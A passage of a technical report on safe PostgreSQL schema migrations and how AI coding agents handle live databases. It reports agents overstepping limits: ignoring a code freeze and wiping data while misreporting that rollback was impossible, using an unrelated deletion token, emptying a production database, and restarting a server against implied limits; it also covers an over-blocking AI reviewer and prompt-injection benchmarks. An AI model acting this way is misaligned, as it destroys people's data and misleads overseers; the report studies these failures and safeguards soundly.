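CREATE INDEX customers_last_name ON customers (last_name);
```

A plain `CREATE INDEX` in PostgreSQL blocks all writes to the table until the index is built. The linter Squawk flags the line, describes the hazard and suggests adding `CONCURRENTLY`, which lets writes continue. It can run before each commit or post its warnings on a pull request.

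Rails migrations consist of Ruby code, so a linter called strong_migrations checks the Ruby methods that a migration calls. ecosyste.ms' *Strong Migrations*, a copy of the tool's manual, defines an operation as dangerous if it blocks reads or writes for more than a few seconds after getting its lock, or has a good chance of causing application errors. The tool stops such a migration with an error message that describes a safer way. A developer who wants to run the command anyway has to wrap it in an explicit override:

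```ruby
safety_assured { remove_column :customers, :name }
```

strong_migrations can't inspect SQL inside a Rails migration, so it blocks all such SQL until the developer adds the override.

Atlas's linter simulates the migration on a separate development database, according to Atlas's *Verifying Migration Safety*. By default it fails the build if a migration drops a table or column, but only warns about a rename, which destroys no data. Teams can make other warnings fail the build too, as Atlas's *Migration Analyzers* explains. Developers can silence a check with a comment in the migration, unless the team has paid for the option to enforce that check.

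Teams can add their own rules. One of Atlas's example rules rejects any migration that contains `DELETE` or `TRUNCATE`, and would have flagged the command that emptied Linear's tables. But Linear's engineers meant to empty two tables, so they could have overridden the rule for what seemed a good reason.

strong_migrations doesn't check down migrations unless a team turns that on. This is a risky default, because reversing an old addition can delete customers' data.

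### Common rules and safer sequences

Most of the rules below come from strong_migrations, and Squawk and Atlas have many of the same ones. Ecto, a database library for the programming language Elixir, publishes a similar list.

| Operation in PostgreSQL | Hazard | Safer sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a column | Running programs fail, and the data is lost | Make the program ignore the column, deploy, then drop it |
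| Rename a column | Programs that use the old name fail | Add a new column and move over in steps, or change the name only in the program's code |
| Change a column's type | PostgreSQL usually rewrites the table and blocks reads and writes | Add a column of the new type and move over in steps |
| Create an index | Writes stop while PostgreSQL builds it | Use `CONCURRENTLY`, outside a transaction |
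| Add a unique constraint | Reads and writes stop while PostgreSQL builds the index | Build a unique index concurrently, then turn it into a constraint |
| Add a foreign key | Writes to both tables stop during a check of every row | Add it as `NOT VALID`, then validate it separately |
| Add a column with a random default | PostgreSQL rewrites the table | Add the column empty, set the default for new rows, then backfill |
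| Use 32-bit ids | The table eventually runs out of ids | Use 64-bit ids from the start |

strong_migrations has a setting that carries out the safer sequence automatically for indexes, foreign keys, `CHECK` constraints and required columns. It can do this because all the work takes place inside the database. Removing or renaming a column also requires a new version of the program, which a migration can't deploy, so for those operations the tool can only stop and give instructions.

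A linter's advice can be wrong. In Squawk's sample output, a command that adds a unique constraint produces two warnings. One correctly recommends building the index concurrently, but the other recommends `NOT VALID`, which PostgreSQL doesn't allow for unique constraints. Following that suggestion would waste an engineer's time but do no damage, because the database would return an error.

### Making a column required without a long lock

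Suppose the company has filled in `first_name` for all 40 million customers and wants PostgreSQL to reject any row without one. It could do this in one command:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ALTER COLUMN first_name SET NOT NULL;
```

PostgreSQL would take `ACCESS EXCLUSIVE`, its strongest lock, and hold it while scanning the whole table for nulls. If it checked a million rows per second, nobody could read a customer record for 40 seconds.

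Atlas' *Safe NOT NULL Migrations on PostgreSQL* describes a longer sequence that avoids this:

```sql
SET lock_timeout = '2s';

ALTER TABLE customers
  ADD CONSTRAINT first_name_present
  CHECK (first_name IS NOT NULL) NOT VALID;

ALTER TABLE customers
  VALIDATE CONSTRAINT first_name_present;

ALTER TABLE customers
  ALTER COLUMN first_name SET NOT NULL;

ALTER TABLE customers
  DROP CONSTRAINT first_name_present;
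```

| Command | Lock on `customers` | Work done under the lock |
|---|---|---|
| `ADD CONSTRAINT ... NOT VALID` | `ACCESS EXCLUSIVE` | Records the rule without reading any rows, which takes milliseconds |
| `VALIDATE CONSTRAINT` | `SHARE UPDATE EXCLUSIVE`, which allows reads and writes | Checks all 40 million rows, which takes about 40 seconds |
| `SET NOT NULL` | `ACCESS EXCLUSIVE` | Skips the scan, because the validated constraint proves that there are no nulls |
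| `DROP CONSTRAINT` | `ACCESS EXCLUSIVE` | Removes the temporary rule, which takes milliseconds |

`NOT VALID` means PostgreSQL hasn't checked the existing rows. It still enforces the rule on every insert and update, so no new nulls can appear during validation. F1's write-only state for constraints works the same way.

If the validation finds a null, the command fails but the constraint stays in place. If the backfill missed Grace Hopper's row and she then changes her address, PostgreSQL will reject the update because `first_name` is still null. The team should therefore finish the backfill before adding the constraint to a live table, rather than correct the rows "at leisure" afterwards, as PostgreSQL's manual allows. Atlas can run a query beforehand and stop the deployment if it finds any nulls.

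The first two commands also need separate transactions, or the 40-second scan would run while the first command's strong lock is still held. Rails wraps each migration in a transaction by default, so strong_migrations puts the validation in a second migration. The last two commands can go in that migration too, because PostgreSQL takes the strong lock only after the scan has finished.

PostgreSQL still scans the table if `SET NOT NULL` and `DROP CONSTRAINT` are combined in one command. In July 2025, a developer on a PostgreSQL mailing list pointed out that this would silently waste a lot of time and proposed documenting it in the manual, which now mentions the exception.

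PostgreSQL 18 shortens the sequence to two commands. It accepts `NOT VALID` on a not-null constraint, so the team can add the constraint and then validate it without a temporary `CHECK`.

The company also has to choose when to make the column required. Once it does, any program version that writes only `name` will fail to add customers, so the company can no longer return to that version. GitLab adds such constraints after deploying the new code. If a release removes a constraint instead, GitLab removes it before deploying the code. In both cases, the database accepts rows from the old and new versions during the deployment.

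### What a linter can't learn from the SQL

A linter that reads only the SQL gives the same warning for a table of 500 rows as for one with 40 million, even though adding a constraint the slow way is harmless on the smaller table. According to the strong_migrations manual, smaller projects probably don't need the tool.

safe-migrate, a newer PostgreSQL linter, also looks up the sizes of the tables in the live database. Its documentation claims that adding an empty text column is safe on 500 rows but takes down the application on 50 million. This is a poor example, because PostgreSQL takes the same brief lock at either size, and the danger comes from the queue that can form behind a waiting change. Size does matter for `SET NOT NULL`, which has to check every row.

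Another approach is to give the linter a summary of the production database. dryrun, a tool from boringSQL, saves the schema, table sizes and column statistics in a file, typically 200 to 500 KB, that developers can use without access to the database. The statistics show whether a column contains nulls, so the tool can predict when `SET NOT NULL` will fail. Its developer recommends refreshing the file every night because the accuracy of the results depends on how current the file is.

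Even a fresh summary can't show which queries will be running when the migration starts. A lock timeout limits the harm, and a team can write an Atlas rule that rejects structural commands without one. strong_migrations suggests a ten-second timeout, which can still leave queries waiting for ten seconds on a busy table.

Linters are weakest at checking whether a backfill is correct. The strong_migrations manual warns that the tool doesn't detect dangerous backfills, even those that lock a table for too long. In an example on boringSQL's site, Anthropic's Claude uses dryrun to make an `email` column required. The migration gives each customer without an address an invented one, such as `unknown-42@example.com`. The constraint then validates, but the company may start sending mail to addresses that don't exist. Someone who knows what the column is for has to decide whether it should be required.

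The documentation for strong_migrations, Squawk and Atlas has no figures on how often the tools miss a dangerous migration or stop a harmless one. Such figures would be hard to interpret for column removals anyway, because strong_migrations stops every removal with the same error, whether or not the team has followed the safe steps. Developers have to type `safety_assured` for each correct removal, and may start doing so out of habit.

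### One column, three releases

GitLab spreads the removal of a column over three releases. Its guide uses the `updated_at` column in the table of users as an example. In release 12.5, developers remove all references to the column and tell Rails to ignore it:

```ruby
ignore_column :updated_at, remove_with: '12.7', remove_after: '2019-12-22'
```

Release 12.6 drops the column, and release 12.7 deletes the ignore rule. The whole process takes about two months, because GitLab publishes a release every month.

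The first two steps have to be in separate releases because running Rails processes keep using their old list of columns. The last step also has to wait, because a process that starts without the ignore rule while the column still exists will put the column back on its list, and the drop will then break that process. The rule includes a version and date so developers know when they can safely delete the rule.

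Many organisations run GitLab on their own servers, where the company can't monitor the deployment. Putting the steps in separate releases ensures that no single upgrade combines them.

GitLab had already documented this procedure when production incident 19079 occurred. The corrective action in GitLab's *Update "Avoiding downtime in migrations" docs* was to expand the explanation of why developers should ignore columns before dropping them. The request for that change doesn't describe the incident, but it implies that someone dropped a column without ignoring it first. An automatic check would be a stronger remedy, because a longer explanation helps only developers who read it.

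BigBinary, a software consultancy, considered another developer's tool that waits at least 30 minutes after a migration before dropping anything. The team rejected it as too complex and chose three separate deployments, backed by a check in RuboCop, a linter for Ruby code. A timer also gives weaker protection, because an old program can still be running after 30 minutes.

GitLab also separates migrations by how long they take and when they run. Its style guide recommends that all the migrations in one deployment take no more than an hour in total, measured on GitLab.com.

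| Type of migration | When it runs | Recommended limit | Example from the name-splitting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Before the new code | 3 minutes | Add `first_name` and `last_name` |
| Post-deployment | Separately from the deployment, in a daily batch | 10 minutes, or 20 for building an index | Drop `name` |
| Background | As a series of small jobs | No fixed total, but each query must take less than a second | Fill in 40 million rows |

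These are guidelines, and GitLab allows exceptions for changes the application can't work without. A test pipeline times each migration on a copy of the database, but the migration can take longer on the real one.

The rules seem workable for a large product. GitLab once let developers mark a migration as requiring downtime, and in four years nobody used the option. GitLab concluded that there is always another way to write the migration.

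### Separate branches for expand and contract

OpenStack's networking service, Neutron, keeps expand and contract scripts in separate directories. Bayer's design for this system, *Online Schema Migrations*, splits an existing migration that created a table, copied data into it and dropped several old columns. The expand script creates the table, and the contract script drops the columns. Bayer expected the application to move most data itself as it ran.

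Each directory has its own sequence of versions, called a branch, and administrators run the branches with separate commands:

```text
neutron-db-manage expand
neutron-db-manage contract
```

In the migration tool Alembic, a contract script can name the expand scripts it depends on, and Alembic will run those first. Prisma's deployment command can run a removal that someone merged too early, but Neutron's `expand` command can't run a removal unless a developer has put it in the expand branch by mistake.

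Bayer also planned for Alembic to sort the operations automatically. When a developer changes the program's description of the database, the tool compares it with the existing schema and writes additions to one script and removals to the other. Nova, OpenStack's service for virtual machines, had already accepted a design that needed no scripts, so developers couldn't put a removal in the wrong place. Bayer objected that this design also kept developers from adjusting unusual cases by hand.

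OpenStack's *Database Migrations* sets out stricter rules for Keystone, the project's identity service. Expand scripts may add structures and insert data but may not change or remove existing data. Contract scripts may only alter or remove things. A migration that does both must be split into two scripts.

Keystone's expand scripts must also create triggers that keep the two structures in sync, so that the old and new releases can each read what the other writes. If no trigger can do this correctly, the script should use triggers to block the writes. Customers would then lose some functions during the upgrade, but the data would stay consistent.

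These branches set the order of the scripts, but an administrator still has to decide when to run `contract`. Bayer's design did not specify how to confirm that running it is safe.

### Showing that nothing uses the old structure

Atlas now warns about every dropped table or column, even an empty one, because programs that still query it will fail. The sample output contains only a reminder to first ship the release that stops using the column, although Atlas' announcement, *Lint*, says the checks show whether that release has shipped. The same announcement describes the order of releases as "invisible in the SQL" and leaves the reviewer to find out whether the release has rolled out.

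For a company's own program, the team can use deployment records to confirm that every running instance contains the ignore rule, including background workers and scheduled jobs. Searching the source code isn't enough, as GitHub's two column drops in August 2025 showed.

Other programs that use the database need their own checks. GitLab's backup tool, for example, lives in a separate codebase and reads a few database views. GitLab's main codebase includes tests that check whether those views still return what the tool needs, so a developer who removes a column the tool needs should see a test fail. This works well for recorded dependencies, but it can't detect unrecorded ones, such as a private script.

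Usage counts can help a team check whether a whole table is still in use. PostgreSQL counts how often queries scan each table, and dryrun saves these counts in its summary file. If a table's count hasn't risen between two summaries a month apart, probably nothing has read the table that month. A nightly backup may also raise the count, so an increase doesn't prove that the table is still in use. PostgreSQL keeps no such count for individual columns, so the team has to check query logs for those.

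If doubts remain, the team can rename the column as a trial before dropping it, as Barnett suggests. *drop column*, a page of advice on risky migrations, recommends the prefix `deprecated_`. Atlas can enforce the rename by allowing drops only for columns whose names start with an agreed prefix, such as `drop_`. The team would still have to put the rename and the drop in separate releases, so that there is time to notice errors before the column is gone.

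Atlas can also require a query to succeed before a drop, and the suggested check is that the column is empty. That suits a column nobody ever used, but the old column in an expand-and-contract migration is normally full. `name` would still hold 40 million names when the team wanted to drop it. A more useful query would check that every customer has a value in `first_name`.

### Migrations that never finish

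Each of these safeguards makes it easier to leave the old structure in place. Atlas' *Destructive Change Policy* shows how to leave drops out of generated migrations unless a database administrator sets a flag. This prevents accidental deletion, but the old columns stay until an administrator makes time to remove them.

GitLab's long-running conversion of ids from 32 to 64 bits takes four releases per table. In the first, developers add a 64-bit column, create a trigger to keep it in sync and start a background job to fill it. The second release swaps the columns after checking that the job has finished. The third removes the trigger and the old column, and the fourth removes the ignore rule.

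For a table of 40 million rows, the extra column takes up at least 320 MB, and its indexes need more space. The trigger adds work to every new row until the third release. If the team stops after the first release, the database still has the extra storage and work, but the table still uses the 32-bit ids and can run out of them.

New GitLab installations have 64-bit ids throughout, but older ones, including GitLab.com, still have 32-bit ids in some tables. GitLab's developers therefore have to support both. One of the guide's examples was due to finish in May 2023, but the guide still refers to a file that lists the ids left to convert. The clean-up process updates this file automatically.

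## How well do AI agents handle database changes?

AI agents are better at writing correct SQL than at applying it safely to a live database. Any leading model can write `ALTER TABLE customers ALTER COLUMN first_name SET NOT NULL`. To run it safely on 40 million rows, an agent must first have PostgreSQL check the rows under a weaker lock. The company may also have limits that the request doesn't mention, such as not restarting the main server during the working day.

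### Three databases that agents wiped

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent could run commands on the app's production database, but Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told it to change nothing without permission. According to his posts at the time, the agent got empty results from some queries and then ran `npm run db:push`, which makes a database match the schema in the program's code. This wiped the records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data.

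The freeze existed only as an instruction, and the agent was developing the app against the database that held the live records. A command suited to development therefore took effect in production before anyone could review what it would delete. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the service would automatically separate development and production databases.

#### PocketOS, April 2026

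PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and customers. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

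The agent needed an access token to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

When asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards and it may not match what led to the action. The one rule the agent quoted word for word was also narrower than its apology implied. It prohibited destructive commands in git, the system that tracks changes to source code, and didn't mention databases.

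The founder and the hosting company, Railway, give conflicting accounts of the outcome, mostly because the founder wrote before the recovery and Railway wrote after it. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

| Question | The founder, before the recovery | The hosting company, after it | What seems right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did PocketOS lose its data? | It restored a three-month-old backup and lost what came later | It got all its data back | A serious outage without permanent loss |
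| Did any recent backup survive? | No, the backups were on the deleted volume | Yes, the company kept separate "disaster backups" offsite | The customer couldn't see or use the backups that survived |
| Could the token have had fewer powers? | No, every token could do everything | Yes, but the widest token was the easiest to create | Narrower tokens existed, but this one could delete production |
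| Could anyone cancel the deletion? | No | Not through the API, though the dashboard allowed 48 hours | The two accounts agree |

6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the founder also confirmed the recovery. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* described PocketOS rebuilding its records by hand, which was true of the first weekend. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the company recovered its data two days later, but also quotes the founder's earlier statement that three months of reservations were gone. Mallett wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor, and 6abc wrongly attributes Cursor to Railway. Cursor was a separate company's product, and Anthropic supplied the model.

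PocketOS was lucky that the agent deleted a whole volume rather than tables inside it. But when another Railway customer lost a volume on April 13, a Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a children's education business that had lost a whole group of tables asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The reply called these "two very different scenarios", because Railway keeps snapshots in case a customer loses a volume, and this customer's volume was intact. An agent that wrongly runs `DROP COLUMN` would leave its owner in the same position as the education business.

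Railway's API had no step between taking a volume out of use and destroying it. Railway's dashboard provided one by delaying deletion for 48 hours, and the company has since added that delay to the API. An engineer creates the same kind of step by renaming a column some days before dropping it.

#### A live database in the place of a test one, July 2026

Three months later, an agent wiped a database with a command that looks harmless. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"; Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about the incident. The developer was reworking some pages of a personal website and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database. The agent had permission to run commands and fix problems with the schema and content.

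The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which finds the differences between two versions of a schema. The command can use a "shadow" database as scratch space. Prisma empties this database before replaying the project's migrations in it. The agent gave the live database's address in the `--shadow-database-url` option, so Prisma emptied the live database instead.

The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost its user records, its reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, disappeared entirely because the project's outdated migrations didn't create them. Within minutes the agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Backups restored only some of the data, but the developer could recover most of it using other sources.

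Comparing two schemas is a planning task and shouldn't require permission to write to production. Here the agent used the same credentials to plan and to act, so a planning mistake was enough to delete the data. A filter for words such as `DROP` would not have helped, because the command contained none. Prisma had already made its software refuse agents' most destructive commands without human consent, but this evidently didn't stop the reset.

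#### Agent failures or tool failures?

Will Madden, who works at Prisma, blames the tools. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) lists a wipe during a code freeze (apparently Lemkin's), an agent that dropped 87 tables after a schema warning, and another that deleted a database and its snapshots. Madden argues that people should be able to delegate database work to an agent without such results.

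This argument is persuasive for the July 2026 case, in which a comparison wiped the database because of one wrong option, but less persuasive for the other two. A safer API would have limited the damage at PocketOS, but the agent still searched for a credential that nobody had given it for the task. Replit's agent acted against an explicit instruction. The article also promotes a new version of Prisma, so there is a commercial reason to present the problem as one that better tools can solve.

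*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. Those cases can't establish how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many changes agents made safely in the same period. People also make these mistakes, as Linear's engineers did when they emptied live tables in 2024.

### What a benchmark on live clusters found

A controlled test can count harmless changes as well as harmful ones. PostgresAI, a company that sells PostgreSQL monitoring, software and consulting, published the results of such a test in *PGAIBench and AAA* (November 2026). The models tested included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. They worked on live clusters while other programs sent queries. Each cluster had two PostgreSQL 18.7 servers, a primary and a replica called the standby. The models'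 tasks included removing unused indexes, making a column required and dropping a very large table.

According to PostgresAI, quiz questions about SQL no longer distinguish between the best models, which can already recite the advice to use a lock timeout, build indexes concurrently and add constraints as `NOT VALID`. Predicting what a command will do to a running system is harder. For example, the setting `max_locks_per_transaction` helps determine how many locks PostgreSQL can track. If an engineer raises it on the primary first, the standby stops applying new changes until it restarts with a value at least as high. Meanwhile, the primary works normally, but reads from the standby return increasingly old data. The engineer can avoid this by running the same commands on the standby first.

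Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score, but on one task whose circumstances implied that the server must not restart, it violated that limit in all five repeats. Three of those runs broke the live primary. The other two stopped in rehearsal only because a threshold the model had set for conditions after the change happened to trip.

A restart disconnects every program using the database, so an experienced administrator would normally ask before doing it. The model failed all five attempts, which suggests consistent behaviour rather than bad luck. Repeating the task and taking the most common answer would not have helped, and there was no higher-scoring model to switch to.

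### One model proposes, a program rehearses, another model reviews

PostgresAI proposes to divide the work among an Analyst, an Actor and an Auditor. The Analyst and the Auditor are AI models, while the Actor is an ordinary program that follows fixed rules. A change goes through these steps:

1. The Analyst investigates the problem and drafts a change request. It can't write to the production database.
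2. The Actor rehearses each step of the request on a clone, a copy of the cluster with its own primary and standby. If a query breaks, a lock blocks other work or the standby stops keeping up, the rehearsal halts.
3. The Auditor reads the request together with the measurements from the clone. It can approve the request, reject it or send it back to the Analyst.
4. The Actor applies the approved steps to production. No other part of the system can write there.

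The rehearsal doesn't rely on a model's judgement, so it adds no model fees and an agent can't get past it by arguing. The design would also have stopped PocketOS's agent from deleting a volume, unless someone had left a more powerful token in a file.

To estimate the benefit, PostgresAI replayed the changes that models had made on the primary when working alone, this time through this process. The rehearsal and the Auditor together blocked 12 of the 13 changes that had caused measured harm and approved 377 of the 378 others.

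These are good results, but they come from the company that designed both the test and the remedy. The company acknowledges that the replay was retrospective and "in-sample", meaning it used the same cases that had exposed the failures, so the remedy could do worse on new ones.

The sample of 13 harmful changes is also small. Even if they were independent, blocking 12 of them would be consistent with a true blocking rate anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%. They probably weren't independent, since three of them presumably came from repeats of the restart task. PostgresAI could not classify some of the 378 other changes, so a few of those approvals may have been mistakes.

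A replay also doesn't show how the Analyst would respond to a rejection. The Analyst might find a safer method, or it might keep rewording the request until the Auditor accepted it. Finding out would require a trial in which the models work together from the start.

### What the rehearsals missed

Rehearsing a change on a cloned database tests it only under the conditions the clone reproduces. PostgresAI gives several examples of changes that look harmless on a copy that is small or has little traffic.

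| Change | On the copy | In production |
|---|---|---|
| Drop an index that the primary never uses | Queries on the primary run as before | A busy query on another server loses the index it needs |
| Make a column required with a plain `SET NOT NULL` | Finishes quickly on a small table | Blocks a large table during a long scan |
| Drop a table | Takes milliseconds with 128 rows | Can stall the standby when the table holds 5.1 TiB |
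| Run a function that creates a temporary table | Works with no idle connections | Slows down when thousands of idle connections are open |

Grok 4.7 made the mistake with the indexes. PostgreSQL counts how often queries use an index, but each server keeps its own count. Suppose the company runs its reports on a separate server that constantly copies the primary, and only those reports search customers by `last_name`. The primary's count for that index is zero. If an agent drops the index there, PostgreSQL drops it on the reporting server too, and every report has to read all 40 million rows. The agent has to check the count on every server before dropping an index, just as a team has to find every program that reads a column before dropping the column.

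The Auditor can also misread a successful rehearsal. GLM-5.3 approved a `SET NOT NULL` change after a fast test on a small table, even though the lock was dangerous. The measurement on the clone was correct, but the Auditor needed to scale it to the size of the real table.

Claude Haiku 5.5 made the opposite error, overreacting to noisy measurements from the clone and blocking almost every change. Such a reviewer would prevent nearly all harm but be of little use, because engineers would soon learn to overrule it. The share of safe changes a reviewer approves therefore matters as much as the share of harmful changes it blocks. For most models, the evidence from the clone cleared up false alarms.

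### Agents repairing broken databases

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairs rather than planned changes. Each of its 106 scenarios involved a problem with a PostgreSQL database that was still serving requests. Six general models and two specialised database agents, both using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, attempted every scenario, for a total of 848 runs.

| Measure | Share of automated runs |
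|---|---|
| Found the cause | 32.7% |
| Fixed the fault | 19.6% |
| Fixed the fault and kept within the safety limits | 12.4% |

More than a third of the successful repairs broke a safety limit, assuming every safe repair also counts as a repair, as the measures seem to imply. The best automated system made a safe repair in 17.9% of runs, compared with 93.4% for the human database administrators used as a reference. The average for all automated systems fell from 19.6% on easy scenarios to 7.6% on hard ones.

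Chen and colleagues published these results in July 2026, and stronger models have come out since. *DiagDBench* (2026), a benchmark that ByteDance researchers published in November, tests how well agents diagnose and repair live databases, using scenarios from administrators' manuals and real incidents at a company. The best agent used GPT-6 Astra, one of the newer models, and scored 56.24. Most of the others scored below 45. The two benchmarks use different scenarios and scoring, so the difference between 17.9% and 56.24 doesn't measure progress, but agents still had trouble with this kind of work even with a newer model.

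Neither benchmark tests migrations directly. In a repair, the agent first has to find out what is wrong, and many runs failed at that point. An agent asked to add a column already knows what to change, so it may well succeed more often.

### Schemas and migrations that agents wrote

*Evaluating LLMs in Database Scenarios* (2026) tests models separately on designing a schema, writing valid commands to create it, writing queries and maintaining the system. A combined score could hide the fact that a model writes perfect `CREATE TABLE` commands but can't maintain the database afterwards.

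Radim Marek, who writes the PostgreSQL site boringSQL, began to suspect that coding agents add too many indexes after reviewing a schema with twelve proposed index removals on a single table. To check, Marek loaded 30 schemas written by models into PostgreSQL and audited 838 indexes across twelve of them, about 70 per schema. Only ten served no requirement (*The unbearable lightness of one more index*, 2026).

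Nearly every index was therefore justifiable, but together they slowed inserts, because the database has to update a table's indexes when a program adds a row, and they competed with the data for memory. A reviewer who sees one migration at a time will probably approve each index, because each has a reason, and will never review the total. Removing surplus indexes later is harder, because someone has to show that no server still needs them, and Grok 4.7 went wrong at that step.

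These were new schemas rather than changes to databases in use, so they can't show how often an agent replacing a live column would start dual writes before the backfill, or wait until all old program versions have stopped before dropping the column. Measuring that would require a test in which old and new program versions run against the same database while the agent works.

The nearest thing to evidence from production is a company's account of its own migration. Agent Swarm makes an open-source system for running groups of agents. Its *SQLite to PostgreSQL in 6 Days* (2026) describes moving its production data to PostgreSQL from a single file managed by SQLite, a small database program. The company had planned to make the move before Christmas. The agents wrote the new storage code in a weekend, and the whole move took six days.

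The team copied the 24 million rows three times, presumably in part to test the new database before depending on it. It switched production over at 01:44, and the first error appeared two minutes later. This is weak evidence that AI agents are reliable, because it is a single success reported by a company that promotes them. But it suggests that agents can already do much of the work in a large migration. The early error is also a reason to keep the old database up to date for a while after the switch, however good the agents' code is.

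## Can an agent's actions be sorted by whether they can be undone?

An operator could let an agent take reversible steps alone and require a person's approval for the rest. Several research groups have built systems on this idea, most of which sort actions into three to five classes. Sorting is fairly easy for extreme cases, such as reading a row or emailing a customer. It is harder for database changes, because the same command may be easy to reverse now and impossible next month.

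### Compensating for a step that has taken effect

To keep long database transactions from delaying shorter ones, *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Each short transaction commits by itself, so other users' transactions can run in between. If the sequence can't finish, the database runs compensating transactions to make up for the steps already committed.

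Suppose Grace Hopper orders a $50 coat from a shop that has ten in stock. The order takes three steps, and the third one fails.

| What happens | Coats in stock | Grace's bank balance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 10 | $200 |
| Step 1: reserve a coat | 9 | $200 |
| Step 2: charge her card | 9 | $150 |
| Meanwhile, another customer buys a coat | 8 | $150 |
| Step 3: book a courier, which fails | 8 | $150 |
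| Compensate for step 2: refund $50 | 8 | $200 |
| Compensate for step 1: return the coat to stock | 9 | $200 |

Restoring the data from before the order would set the stock to ten, but the shop has only nine coats left. Compensation gets the number right because it adds one coat to the current figure. But it doesn't erase what happened. Grace's bank statement shows a charge and a refund, and if the charge had overdrawn her account, she might still owe a fee. *A Reversible Perspective on Petri Nets and Event Structures* (2023) describes compensation as reversing a step's effects only "to the extent possible".

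Compensations can also fail. The formal model in *Static vs Dynamic SAGAs* (2010) treats this as a catastrophic event that ends the whole process. If the refund failed, someone at the shop would have to sort it out by hand.

Until the final drop, an expand-and-contract migration resembles a saga, because each step commits before the next starts and engineers can undo it with a further change.

### Five classes for an agent's tools

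*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five "Reversibility Classes". Its published registry labels 536 tools on 20 servers. Agents reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to other software.

| Class | Meaning | Example from the registry | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Run a read-only SQLite query | Act alone | 333 |
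| R1 | Restorable | Commit a change in git | Act, then notify someone | 31 |
| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Create a table in SQLite | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3 | Hard to recover, for example because a person has to help | Close a browser tab | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4 | Irreversible | Run a SQLite query that writes data | Never act alone | 115 |

For an action to count as exactly restorable, it has to meet three requirements:

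- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- The agent, or whoever it acts for, already has the permissions to write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Dropping a column can't be undone unless a copy of its data exists. PocketOS lacked the permissions to restore its deleted database itself, because only the hosting company could use the surviving backups. If an agent sends customers' phone numbers to a stranger, restoring a backup doesn't undo the disclosure.

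A single label per tool is crude, since the same SQL tool can change one row or empty a table. The registry therefore gives such a tool the class of its most harmful use, and rules can lower the class for narrowly defined requests. A query that starts with `SELECT` isn't necessarily harmless, because it may call a function that deletes rows. Tools the registry doesn't cover count as R4 unless their makers have supplied trusted hints about what they do.

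Operators can also lower some actions to class R1 by first saving a copy of the earlier state. The software then requires confirmation of the copy before each call, and returns the action to its higher class if the copy failed. The software doesn't make the copy and can't verify that it is complete.

### What the classes caught in recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested the classes on records of 2,158 agent runs from two benchmarks. AgentDojo plants attackers' instructions in material that an agent reads, and τ²-bench simulates customer service. For each recorded action, the software computed whether it would have paused to ask for approval.

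Attackers achieved their goal in 47 of the 949 runs in which their instructions appeared. In 29 of those 47, the researchers could link the attack to a particular action. They compared their software, including a "session guard" that takes the agent's earlier actions into account, with two simpler rules.

| Rule | Linked attack actions paused, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
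|---|---|---|
| High-severity rule | 9 | 1,087 |
| Read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with the session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The guard caught 11 more attacks than the read/write rule and made nine more approval requests. It caught all 11 because of how it treats web visits. Opening a page looks like a read, but an agent can leak data by putting it in the address it requests. Once an agent has read any data, the guard therefore treats every action that could send data out as R4, unless the operator has approved the destination. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reads, the number of attacks it caught fell back to 18. The improvement therefore came from spotting possible disclosure, not from judging which writes someone could reverse.

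The classes also barely reduced the need for approvals. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, the guard would have let 119 finish without interruption, compared with 118 for the read/write rule. Saving copies of files beforehand removed just one approval request from the harmless runs.

All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A replay also can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful requests or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

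The labels are also uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. Sufi co-wrote the paper and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them, so this was not an independent check.

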